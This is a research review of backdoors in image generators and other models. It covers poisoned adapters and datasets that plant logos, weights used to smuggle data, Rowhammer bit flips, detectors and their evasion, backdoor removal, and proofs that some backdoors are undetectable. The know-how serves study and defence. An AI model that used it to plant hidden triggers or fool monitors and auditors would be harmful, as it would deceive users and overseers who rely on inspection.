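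But a trigger that people use naturally also exposes the backdoor if the result is plainly wrong, such as a cat when the prompt asks for a cool car. A logo on a shirt is a more plausible goal, because it has commercial value and doesn't spoil the picture. The uploader can also dismiss it as a quirk of the model, which is hard to refute when the base model draws the same logo in one picture out of seven. The secret phrase avoids accidental discovery, since only people who know it see its effect. It also works without unsuspecting users, as long as a platform runs the file.

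Platforms could screen adapters before publishing them, but the tools that Chen and colleagues tried aren't ready for this. In its best setting, PEFTGuard, a detector that reads an adapter's weights, classified 84 of 100 test adapters correctly. It caught all 50 poisoned adapters but wrongly flagged 16 of the 50 harmless ones. With targets that it hadn't seen in training, it wrongly flagged 44% of harmless adapters. According to a case study that Chen and colleagues cite, Civitai trains about 868,000 adapters a month. If people published a tenth of those, a false alarm rate of one in three would leave moderators with nearly 30,000 harmless adapters to clear each month.

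Searching for the trigger itself was more informative but much slower, taking more than 24 hours on a data-centre graphics card for a single adapter. The search didn't find the exact trigger word, but it found other prompts that produced traces of the planted content, including fragments of text like the web address.

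## Changes that need no trigger, hidden data and memory faults

Searching for a trigger won't reveal a change that has none. An altered model may put a logo into its pictures whatever the user types. Another model's weights may hold somebody's private data while its pictures stay normal. The weights may also change in the computer's memory after the user has loaded a clean file.

### Logos in answer to ordinary prompts

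An attacker who wants to change the pictures for every prompt can't hide the change by leaving some prompts unaffected, so the change itself has to be hard to notice.

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used training data to make an image generator add a logo to its pictures without a trigger. They blended the logo into the pictures of a dataset, for instance on a backpack, and left the captions unchanged. In their scenario, the attacker shares the dataset online and never modifies a model directly. Someone else downloads the dataset, fine-tunes a generator on it and gets pictures with the logo.

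The attack works because no caption mentions the logo. The denoiser can't tie it to any particular word, so it learns the logo as something pictures tend to contain. Jang and colleagues first showed the effect by fine-tuning SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that didn't describe the toy. It then appeared in every picture generated from prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene".

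Logos appeared less reliably. These are the average shares of pictures with the logo, over eight invented logos:

| Training pictures with the logo | General dataset | Tarot card dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

An attack without a trigger needs more poisoned data. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on backpacks, poisoning 5% of the general dataset gave a rate of 48.5%. The trigger-free version didn't reach that rate even with every picture poisoned. It did work on FLUX, a diffusion transformer, at a rate of 23.9% on the general dataset, so unlike the formula edits, it isn't limited to older designs.

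An inspector can find such a logo without guessing a prompt. If it appears in 10.5% of pictures, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 28 pictures will contain it. The inspector still has to notice it, which is difficult when the logo is unfamiliar and fits the scene. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could spot the repeated pattern in the training data when shown several pictures together.

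### A hint that another model redraws

The logo can also be almost invisible. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) study people who make a picture with one model and edit it with another. In their compromised-model setting, the victim downloads an altered copy of FLUX.1-dev. For example, it draws a person holding flowers, with a faint Chanel logo in the plain background. When the victim asks a separate, unaltered editing model to replace the flowers with a handbag, that model draws a Chanel bag.

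Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one model for each of six logos, two of which they had made up. Where the hint was present, Gemini 2.5 Flash turned it into a visible logo in 44.2% of cases and GPT Image 1.5 in 43.2%. Some hints were strong enough for a person to notice before the edit. Excluding those, the rates were 31.2% and 33.2%, which average to the 32.2% in the abstract. In the introduction they call this a share of edited images, but they counted only pictures in which the altered model had planted the hint, so the share of all pictures is lower.

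Sun and colleagues also picked prompts that suited each logo. In a separate test, they added a faint Mercedes-Benz logo directly to pictures. Gemini drew the logo 45% of the time when asked to add a car, but only 4% of the time when asked to add a bag. For an average user, whose requests vary, the effect would be much rarer than the headline figure. Repainting the smooth background before the edit kept the logo out in 92.3% of cases.

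The user sees nothing wrong until the second model edits the picture, and will probably blame the editor. To find the real cause, someone would have to give the same editor a picture from a reference copy of the generator.

### Planted or learned by accident

Generators also draw logos that nobody planted. With unaltered pictures, the editors in Sun and colleagues' tests still produced one of the six logos 2.7% of the time on average, most often Apple's. Sun and colleagues also tried Jang and colleagues' method with their faint logos, and only Apple's and McDonald's appeared. They suspect that the model drew these because they are common, not because of the poisoning.

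A planted bias and an accidental one can be identical in the weights, since the same training procedure produces both. They differ in how the pattern got into the data. If a generator keeps drawing a company's logo, one useful test is to train a second model on the dataset without the suspicious pictures, or with older copies of them. If the logo disappears, the dataset was the cause. If the older copies lack the logo, somebody edited the pictures. Neither result shows that anyone wanted to influence a model. A dataset full of one company's product photographs would teach a model to draw its logo even if nobody intended it.

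The logo is some evidence of tampering. Jang and colleagues used logos that SDXL couldn't draw beforehand, and if an obscure brand's logo suddenly appears in a model's images, it is harder to explain as innocent than Apple's logo would be.

A shifted bias adds no such foreign object to the pictures. Orgad and colleagues found that only 4% of an unaltered Stable Diffusion's pictures of a CEO showed women. The kind of edit they used to raise such shares could presumably also lower them. If someone cut this share to 2%, an inspector would need about 1,140 pictures from the altered model and as many from a reference copy to detect the change, by the same calculation that gave 93 for the doctors with glasses.

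### Weights as a container

Someone can also use a model to smuggle data. The pictures it draws or the labels it assigns are then only a cover, and the person harmed may never use the model.

*High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies platforms that let researchers train models on patients' scans and take away the finished models, but not the scans. An insider compresses each image into 512 numbers, writes them into the model's starting weights and trains the model as usual, which changes the numbers a little. Outside the platform, the insider reads the numbers back and uses a separate network to turn them into approximate images.

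A 30-megabyte model has about 7.8 million weights. Thellier and colleagues stored 1,641 images in a tenth of them, and 99 brain scans of 153 slices each in nearly all of them. Surprisingly, the model still works, probably because training needs to move each weight only slightly from its starting value. They used classifiers and models that outline tumours, not image generators, and didn't test whether the recovered scans would identify a patient or support a diagnosis.

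Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hiding Images in Diffusion Models by Editing Learned Score Functions*, used a diffusion model as the container. The score function is another name for the denoiser's estimate of the noise. Given a noisy picture z at step t, one can use this estimate ε_θ to guess the clean picture in a single step:

x = (z − √(1 − ā) · ε_θ(z, t)) / √ā

where ā, a number between 0 and 1, falls as the noise increases. Chen and colleagues choose a secret grid of noise and a secret step, and train the denoiser so that this formula returns the hidden picture for exactly that pair. A second term in the objective keeps the estimates for ordinary noisy pictures close to the original model's. This is the two-part objective of a trained backdoor, with the noise and the step as the trigger. The recipient needs only the number that generates the noise and the number of the step. A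 user who starts from random noise will practically never hit on the pair.

Hiding a picture of 256 by 256 pixels took about 11 minutes on one graphics card and raised the model's FID from 7.46 to 8.39. At 32 by 32 pixels, the FID barely changed. The models in the main tests generate small pictures or images of bedrooms and take no prompt, so the method's effect on a text-to-image model is unknown.

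### Why capacity, quality and survival conflict

Weights that have to hold particular values to store hidden data can't be adjusted as freely for the model's real task. The data also has to survive later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, so each weight can hold less of it.

Suppose a weight can lie anywhere in a range of width 0.2. If later changes move it by at most 0.0001 in either direction, it can hold 1,000 distinguishable levels, or about 10 bits of data. If fine-tuning moves it by up to 0.01, only 10 levels remain, or 3.3 bits. Spreading the data over more weights makes up for the loss but constrains more of them. The sender could also freeze the weights that carry data and train only the rest for the task, which at least keeps the original training from disturbing the data.

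Thellier and colleagues measured these effects on a model that outlines brain tumours. The first column of figures shows how much its outlines overlap the correct ones, and the other two show how similar the recovered images are to the originals. A perfect score is 100 in all three.

| Version | Quality on the task | Recovered images | Recovered images after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden data | 77.0 | – | – |
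| Full method | 73.9 | 83.2 | 68.2 |
| Without preparing the codes for disturbance | 74.2 | 80.3 | 53.5 |
| With the data weights frozen | 68.7 | 85.0 | 72.4 |

Freezing gives the best images but the worst tumour outlines. An older method, which stores compressed images bit by bit, left the task score at 77.0 and recovered images with a similarity of 95.4. But it could fit only 67 images, and pruning the model or storing its weights with fewer bits sharply degraded them.

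The same conflict appears in Chen and colleagues' larger model. With four hidden pictures instead of one, the recipient still recovered each one almost as accurately, but the typical pixel difference between the model's ordinary pictures and the original model's nearly doubled. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a hidden picture survives fine-tuning, and they list resistance to pruning and compression as future work.

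### What one bit can do

A program often stores each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction m. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^s · 2^(e − 15) · (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, the sign and fraction are zero and the stored exponent e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Changing the first exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Changing the last bit of the fraction gives about 0.5005. The first exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, and therefore in nearly all weights.

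An attacker can flip bits without permission to write to them. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells and refresh the charge many times a second. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, charge leaks from cells in nearby rows and some bits flip. Researchers had long known that this attack, called Rowhammer, works on the main memory of computers. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to achieve it on a separate graphics card, where most large models run.

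Lin and colleagues found eight bits that they could flip in the parts they tested of an NVIDIA A6000's memory. The attacker runs an ordinary program on a card that the victim also uses, and arranges for the victim's weights to occupy the vulnerable spot. The researchers tried four of the flips on five image classifiers. Two flips hit the first exponent bit of a weight, and either one alone cut the accuracy of ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08% or less. The other two hit the fraction and barely changed accuracy. These figures are the worst of 50 random placements, but eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

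Two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080, showed no bit flips. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair faults, would have stopped the attack on the A6000. Lin and colleagues write that systems leave it off by default on such cards. In their tests, turning it on slowed machine learning by 3% to 10%.

Storing weights as small integers limits how much a bit flip can change each one, but such models usually keep a few values at higher precision. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped arbitrary bits in those values without knowing any weights or opening the model file. In the median run on a real machine, the scores of four language models on a multiple-choice test fell to 25%, no better than guessing.

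### From sabotage to a planted behaviour

A classifier's owner will notice if it gets everything wrong, so a hidden change requires flipping particular bits. *TBT* (2019) introduced the idea of planting a backdoor by flipping bits in a model already in use. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reports the first such attack on real hardware. OneFlip later reduced the number of bits to one.

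Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, doubt that these attacks work reliably. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, in a different pattern on every chip, and hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't mean to flip. A backdoor that works on one machine may therefore fail on another. Roy and colleagues plan the backdoor around all the flips a given chip produces. On three chips, their attack succeeded close to 90% of the time, and the two small classifiers stayed above 83% accuracy on normal pictures. The attacker has to study the victim's memory first, so the method suits a cloud machine that runs the same model for a long time.

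An attacker who also supplies the model can train it so that fewer bits need to be flipped later. Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, trained classifiers that label the attacker's chosen picture correctly until, on average, a single bit is flipped. Testing the published model's answers doesn't reveal the attack, because the model mislabels the picture only after the flip.

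All these attacks leave the file on disk intact, so verifying its checksum or signature won't detect the change. Reloading the model removes the change until the attacker repeats the attack. The operator has to check the weights in memory to detect it, as Tyukin and colleagues recommended for their own attack.

### The missing demonstration on an image generator

Bit-flip research has moved from classifiers to language models. *SBFA* (2025) breaks them with one flip, and *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) makes them generate text until they reach their length limit. Nobody seems to have published a demonstration on an image generator. Breaking one should be possible, since image generators run on the same hardware and store their weights in the same formats. A bit flip that raised a denoiser weight to 32,768 would probably spoil every picture, and the user would notice the damage at once.

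Planting a behaviour is much harder. EvilEdit changes about 19 million numbers to turn cats into zebras, and edits confined to a single layer mostly failed in Guo and colleagues' tests. A Rowhammer attacker can make perhaps a few dozen bit flips. To demonstrate the attack convincingly, researchers would have to find a handful of bits that produce the zebra for the chosen prompts and leave other pictures nearly identical to those a reference copy makes from the same noise. They would have to make those flips in real memory, along with the unwanted flips that accompany them, and repeat the result on more than one chip. They should also test cards with error correction switched on, because operators can already use that defence.

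## Finding a backdoor in an image generator

Most backdoor detectors for image generators run alongside the model and check prompts for signs of a trigger, so that the operator can block the picture. This can protect a model in use, but an inspector can't use it to check a newly downloaded checkpoint for a backdoor, because the inspector would first have to type the trigger. A few methods look for traces of a backdoor in the weights instead.

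Researchers often rate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but blocking prompts in practice requires one.

### Triggers that take over the whole picture

T2IShield (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the model's attention maps, which normally differ from word to word because each word affects its own part of the picture. If a trigger forces the model to draw one fixed picture, the maps of all the words become similar. One version of T2IShield measures this similarity as a single number and compares it with a threshold, and the other analyses how the maps vary together.

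UFID checks only finished pictures. It makes several variations of a prompt, generates a picture from each and flags the prompt if the pictures are too similar. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) call it the only purely black-box detector they know of.

Both methods rely on the trigger dominating the picture. EvilEdit turns the cat into a zebra, but the rest of the scene still follows the prompt, so the maps stay distinct and the pictures still vary. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* reports tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The second version of T2IShield had an AUROC of 94.1% when the trigger replaced the whole prompt, but only 57.8% against EvilEdit. UFID's AUROC against EvilEdit was 42.7%, slightly worse than guessing.

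A detector can also fail because of its threshold. IBA is an attack triggered by a sentence structure, such as that of "The child at table drew on big paper". In one comparison, the first version of T2IShield had an AUROC of 94.1% against IBA, so its scores separated triggered from clean prompts well. But with its preset threshold, it caught almost none of the triggered prompts.

### Testing a prompt word by word

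NaviT2I, the method that *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense* introduces, doesn't require the trigger to affect the whole picture. It replaces one word of the prompt at a time with blank padding, skipping words such as "the", and measures how much this changes the activity inside the denoiser. For the k-th word it computes

V_k = δ(c, c_k) / D(c, c_k)

where c is the prompt, c_k is the prompt without that word, δ is the average change in the outputs of the denoiser's layers, added up over the layers, and D is the distance between the two prompts' text vectors. Dividing by D keeps a word from looking suspicious just because it matters to the meaning. The prompt's score is the largest V_k divided by the average of the others, leaving out the top quarter.

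NaviT2I runs only the first denoising step for each version of the prompt. Its developers prove that, under certain assumptions, the prompt's influence on the noise estimate shrinks exponentially as the noise decreases. When they switched between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through generation, the picture followed the prompt used in the early steps. Checking a typical caption takes about seven runs of the denoiser, compared with 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID.

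Across eight attack settings, the average AUROC was 96.3%. The weakest results were 85.5% for EvilEdit and 89.7% for a full-sentence trigger, "I like this photo." NaviT2I flags a prompt if its score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for clean prompts. If those scores follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, this rule flags about 11.5% of harmless prompts.

*Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, by Xu, Zhong and colleagues, presents GrainPS, a detector for the effect that EvilEdit produces. GrainPS pairs each word of a prompt with each object the prompt names, then compares the key and value outputs for the pair, such as "beautiful cat", with those for the object alone, "cat". The outputs are similar in a clean model but far apart in a model with EvilEdit's backdoor.

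Some harmless pairs are also far apart, such as "motorcycle store" and "store". GrainPS therefore subtracts the similarity between the same two phrases in BERT, a separate language model. "Motorcycle store" and "store" are also dissimilar in BERT, so the difference stays small. But BERT gives "beautiful cat" and "cat" a high similarity, so a backdoor that separates them produces a large difference. Lyu and colleagues' check for adapters makes much the same comparison using the clean base model. Because GrainPS uses BERT instead, it needs no clean copy of the suspect model.

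On Stable Diffusion v1.4, GrainPS detected 90.6% of EvilEdit's triggered prompts, compared with 33.0% for T2IShield. It also identifies the likely trigger word, which helps in studying or removing the backdoor. But GrainPS examines words in pairs, outside their sentence, so it would probably miss SemBD, whose trigger is a whole scene that two words alone don't activate.

### Following attention from step to step

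The group that developed T2IShield later turned from the shape of the attention maps to the speed at which they change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, follow the marker that the program adds at the end of every prompt, whose vector summarises the whole text. With clean prompts, attention to this marker changes faster in the early steps than attention to the words. With triggered prompts it usually changes more slowly. The simpler version of their detector, DAA, adds up over a few early steps j

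‖M_L^(j+1) − M_L^j‖ − average over the other tokens i of ‖M_i^(j+1) − M_i^j‖

where M_i^j is the attention map of token i at step j and L is the end marker. A low total suggests a trigger. A more elaborate version also models how the maps influence one another.

The elaborate version needs only six denoising steps, and its average AUROC over five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4 was 87.7%. It did well against IBA (97.5%), less well against EvilEdit (80.2%) and poorly against BadT2I (61.3%). Its developers built six backdoors with each attack, chose the detector's settings using four of them and tested it on the other two. DAA was therefore tested on new triggers but only on types of attack it had been tuned for, an advantage that a real defender may not have.

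Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, actively disturb the model. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

softmax(λ · QKᵀ / √d) · V

In the earlier example, where "cat" got a share of 0.88 and "sofa" 0.12, λ = 2 raises the share of "cat" to 0.98 and λ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.73. SET measures how much such changes shift the layer's output, for several values of λ and in several layers. Clean prompts usually produce small, smooth shifts, whereas triggered ones produce larger and less regular ones. The direction can vary between attacks, so SET learns the range of normal responses from a small set of clean prompts and flags whatever falls outside it.

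Li and colleagues report an average AUROC 9.1% higher than the best earlier method's, with the largest gains for triggers hidden in natural sentences. They assume no knowledge of the attack.

SET, DAA, GrainPS and T2IShield all rely on cross-attention layers, which joint transformers don't have. They also require access to the model's internals, so users can run them on a downloaded model but not on a hosted service.

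### Noise logs for an outside auditor

*Backdoor Sentinel* addresses this second situation, in which a company runs a generator as a service and won't show its weights to an auditor, but agrees to hand over the denoiser's noise estimates during generation. The detector, TNC-Detect, computes the mean squared difference between the estimates at neighbouring steps. For clean prompts, this difference follows a stable pattern. A trigger pulls the model towards another picture, which makes the difference spike at some steps.

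The auditor records the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the difference at each step for 500 clean prompts. TNC-Detect flags a new prompt if its difference exceeds

μ_t + k_t σ_t

at any monitored step, with k_t between 2.5 and 6. A fixed limit works less well because every additional step is another chance of a false alarm. With k fixed at 3, and independent, normally distributed values, 30 steps would flag about 4% of clean prompts. TNC-Detect therefore uses a strict limit in the early steps, where most backdoors show, and a looser one later.

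On Stable Diffusion v1.4, TNC-Detect classified 86.1% of prompts correctly on average over five attacks, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I. TNC-Detect's accuracy was only 74.4% against EvilEdit. Its average was lower on SDXL, at 78.5%.

Changing the guidance setting, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture, can also make the detector fail. The setting affects the size of the noise estimates, so a baseline recorded at one setting is unreliable at another. To avoid this, the auditor can record a baseline for each setting.

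An attacker who knows about TNC-Detect can train the model to keep neighbouring estimates similar. This weakened detection but visibly harmed the pictures. BadT2I's backdoor had a success rate of zero when it was confined to the late steps that the detector doesn't monitor. The scheme also relies on the company's honesty, since a company that knew about the backdoor could send logs from a clean model.

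### Looking for traces in the weights

All these detectors rely on the model behaving differently on triggered and clean prompts. If a model adds a logo whatever the user types, the supposedly clean prompts used for calibration produce the logo too, so the detectors have no difference to find. Inspecting the weights doesn't require finding a trigger or waiting for one to appear in a prompt.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEDiff*, report that planting a backdoor leaves traces of this kind. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, and backdoor training makes these gradients accumulate abnormally, which they call enrichment. They also found that only a limited set of denoising steps matters much for planting the backdoor. Their detector models the enrichment in the weights together with differences between steps, and detects up to 99.8% of backdoors. The same observations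 also help attackers. By concentrating on what matters for the backdoor, Pan and colleagues planted backdoors up to 15 times as fast and with 82% less memory.

The 99.8% detection rate is a best case, and a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since a detector that flagged every model would catch every backdoor. The detector also relies on a signal left by training, which EvilEdit may not leave because it computes its change by formula and accumulates no gradients. Counting singular values exposes the face recognition edit but doesn't help with EvilEdit, because its matrices normally keep their full rank. There are proofs that no efficient test can find certain specially constructed backdoors.

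### Damage to neighbouring words

According to *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, poisoning the text encoder permanently distorts concepts related to the target, even if the prompt contains no trigger. The paper attributes this to a low-rank deformation of the space of text vectors, centred on the target, which makes the encoder more sensitive there. The distortion then spreads to words with similar meanings. If the target is a zebra, prompts for horses or donkeys might change as well.

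In principle, this makes such backdoors easier to find. An inspector with a reference copy of the encoder could run a dictionary through both versions and see which words shifted most. A computer can quickly check 30,000 words, but those words form 900 million two-word phrases, any of which could be the trigger. A cluster of shifted words around "zebra" would suggest the target, but not the trigger.

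The inspector needs a reference copy to tell whether a vector has shifted, and even then, harmless fine-tuning on safari pictures could explain the shift. An attacker can also limit the drift, as SemBackdoor does by protecting the directions that ordinary text uses most. Drift therefore justifies examining a file more closely but doesn't prove that it contains a backdoor.

### Comparing the detectors

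The published figures don't give a reliable ranking, because each group builds its own backdoors and test prompts. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to solve this problem. It runs nine attacks under one protocol and sorts their targets into five types: a fixed image, a patch, an added object, a replaced object and a new style. It measures how well the attack works, how well the model still draws clean prompts, and how much time and poisoned data the attack needs. It uses GPT-4o to judge most types of target and to check whether the picture still shows the rest of the prompt, which a plain success rate doesn't measure.

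The benchmark is less useful for defences. Of the four it includes, TERD and Elijah deal with triggers in the starting noise. T2IShield deals with triggers in the prompt, as does a method that alters the prompt's characters or words so that the trigger no longer works. The benchmark has none of the later detectors, so it can't show whether NaviT2I is better than DAA, for example.

The nearest substitute is to compare what different groups measured for the same detectors. These are AUROC figures for three attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with T2IShield in its second version and DAA in its more elaborate one:

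| Detector | Tested by | BadT2I | EvilEdit | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | NaviT2I's developers | 62.1% | 57.8% | 68.5% |
| T2IShield | DAA's developers | 50.3% | 64.5% | – |
| T2IShield | TNC-Detect's developers | 51.4% | 50.1% | 68.7% |
| NaviT2I | its own developers | 97.0% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
| NaviT2I | TNC-Detect's developers | 95.4% | 74.8% | 65.8% |
| DAA | its own developers | 61.3% | 80.2% | – |
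| TNC-Detect | its own developers | 96.7% | 80.4% | 81.3% |

All three groups found T2IShield weak against these attacks. Their results differ most for NaviT2I on personalisation attacks, where its AUROC was 99.8% in its own developers' tests but 65.8% in those run by TNC-Detect's developers. The two groups used different triggers, and NaviT2I's developers kept only the triggered prompts that had activated the backdoor. TNC-Detect's developers also found that their version of the attack acts mainly in the middle or later steps, while NaviT2I checks only the first step. As expected, each new detector does best in its own developers' tests, so their ranking remains uncertain. EvilEdit is difficult for all the detectors.

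Results for newer models are scarce and conflicting. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a joint transformer, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 99.9% against a text encoder backdoor that replaced the whole prompt, and 82.8% against one that changed the style. But in the TNC-Detect paper's test on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, NaviT2I did no better than guessing against BadT2I, which trains the backdoor into the denoiser. TNC-Detect, adapted to compare latents instead of noise estimates, averaged 87.6% in the same test. The location of the backdoor may explain NaviT2I's failure, but nobody has tested both locations on the same transformer.

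### Removing a backdoor

A defender can detect a backdoor and still be unable to remove it. Detection only requires deciding whether something is suspicious, but removal requires changing the weights so that the trigger stops working, the model interprets the prompt correctly again and other pictures stay the same.

Fine-tuning a model on clean pictures is unlikely to remove a backdoor, because those pictures don't involve the trigger. The EvilEdit and SemBD backdoors both largely survived such fine-tuning. Unlearning methods train or edit the model so that it no longer responds to the trigger, but the defender usually has to know what the trigger is.

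Even a known trigger can be hard to erase without damaging the model. Wang, Gu and colleagues used the concept-editing method UCE to erase the meaning of "beautiful dog" in a model where the phrase produced zebras. The attack's success rate fell from 46.8% to 0.6%, but the FID for clean prompts rose from 36.3 to 112.4, which means the model produced far worse images. It also still couldn't generate a beautiful dog, because UCE had removed the link to zebras without restoring the phrase's original meaning.

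Their own method, TNC-Detox, starts from one prompt that the detector has flagged. A language model adds extra description before and after the prompt to produce 100 variants and leaves the original words intact, so the trigger stays in even though nobody knows which word it is. An unaltered reference model and the suspect model each draw pictures for these variants. Fine-tuning then reduces

‖ε_θ(z_ref) − ε‖² + λ · cos(ε_θ(z_ref), ε_θ(z_poison))

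where z_ref and z_poison are noisy versions of the reference model's and the suspect model's pictures, ε is the noise added to the former, and ε_θ is the suspect model's noise estimate under the flagged prompt. The first term teaches the model to produce the correct picture for the prompt. The second separates its treatment of the correct picture from its treatment of the planted one. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found anomalies, and takes about 3 minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

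Over four attacks, this cut the average success rate from 84.9% to 1.5%. According to the abstract, the method neutralises 98.5% of triggered samples, but that share includes the 15.1% for which the attack had already failed before the repair. The average FID for clean prompts stayed about the same, at 42.4 compared with 42.9. Quality fell for three of the attacks, with the FID for EvilEdit rising from 36.3 to 44.4, but a large improvement for personalisation offset these losses in the average.

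TNC-Detox needs a reference model that responds normally to the flagged prompt, but the two models can have different designs. Wang and colleagues repaired SDXL with pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Someone who has a clean copy of the same model can use it instead of repairing the altered one. Repair makes sense for a company that has fine-tuned the altered model on its own data and doesn't want to lose that fine-tuning. The method also repairs only the behaviour that the flagged prompt reveals. EvilEdit can put five backdoors in one model, and removing one may leave the other four.

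### Most alarms would be false

About half of the test prompts in these experiments contain a trigger. Backdoors are presumably rare on a real platform, so an alarm there is much more likely to be false.

Suppose that 0.1% of the roughly 868,000 adapters that Civitai reportedly trains each month are malicious (nobody knows the real share) and that the platform scans them all with a detector that catches 95% of malicious adapters and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

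| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 868 | 867,000 |
| Flagged | 825 | 17,340 |

Fewer than 5% of the flagged adapters are malicious, so moderators would have to examine about 22 to find one, and 43 malicious adapters would still get through.

Raising the detection rate would barely change the share of flagged files that are malicious. At 99.8%, the best figure in *STEDiff*, the detector would catch 866 malicious adapters, but the share would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% instead would raise it to almost half. A second test with the original error rates, applied only to flagged files, would raise it to 69% if the two tests made their mistakes independently. They probably wouldn't, since an unusual but harmless adapter could easily mislead both.

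The same arithmetic applies to prompts. When Xu and colleagues tested GrainPS on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, 92% of the prompts it flagged contained a trigger. It detected 91% of the triggered prompts, which implies that it also flagged about 8% of the clean ones. If only one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, about 1% of flagged prompts would contain one, and a service that blocked every flagged prompt would refuse about one harmless prompt in thirteen. An operator could instead collect the flagged prompts and look for a word that GrainPS flags repeatedly in one model but not in others.

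## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Experiments alone can't settle whether some future scanner could catch every backdoor, because a detector that misses one attack can be improved. Cryptography gives a partial answer. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for certain classifiers, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one unless it also solves a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

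### What "undetectable" means

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can make tiny changes to any application, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

Let h be a classifier from the normal training program and h̃ one from the attacker's program. The key turns an input x into a nearby input x′ to which h̃ gives the opposite label. An inspector runs a test A, which outputs 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

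|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| is negligible.

The security parameter n is comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An efficient test that wrongly flags 2% of clean models therefore also flags almost exactly 2% of backdoored ones.

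Black-box undetectability assumes an inspector who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while white-box undetectability assumes one who also has every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability, which means that someone who has seen many activated inputs still can't make a new one. This property limits who can use the backdoor but doesn't affect whether an inspector can find it.

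### A signature as the trigger

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature checker to a finished classifier. The checker reads one part of each input as a message, one bit as the label the attacker wants, and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid for the message and the label, the modified model outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs the original classifier's answer. Anyone who finds an input on which the modified model's output differs from the original's has found a valid signature, so finding such an input without the private key is as hard as forging a signature.

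A plain password would also be safe from random queries, but an inspector could read it in the weights. The signature checker contains only the public key, so even someone with all the weights can't activate the backdoor. An inspector may still recognise the checker, so the construction is only black-box undetectable. The construction works for any classifier and is non-replicable.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that gradient descent leaves unchanged, by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote, which can't change the majority, so the gradient is zero. In practice, a user who tried to fine-tune the model would find it odd that nothing changed.

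### A secret direction in random weights

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues chose a type of model in which many weights are supposed to be random. A classifier with random Fourier features computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The program draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the shifts bᵢ at random, and training then adjusts only the wᵢ.

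The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding k to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ · k is 2.5, adding k raises the value to 2.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Since every term in the sum changes sign, so does the label. The attacker runs the training program as written on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers.

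Along the direction of k, the vectors gᵢ gather in evenly spaced bands, which gave the distribution the nickname "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows k can see the bands at once. Finding them without k is a form of the problem called continuous learning with errors. Its solver receives pairs (y, z), where y is a random vector, and has to decide whether z is a random number between 0 and 1 or the fractional part of

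γ(y · s) + a small error

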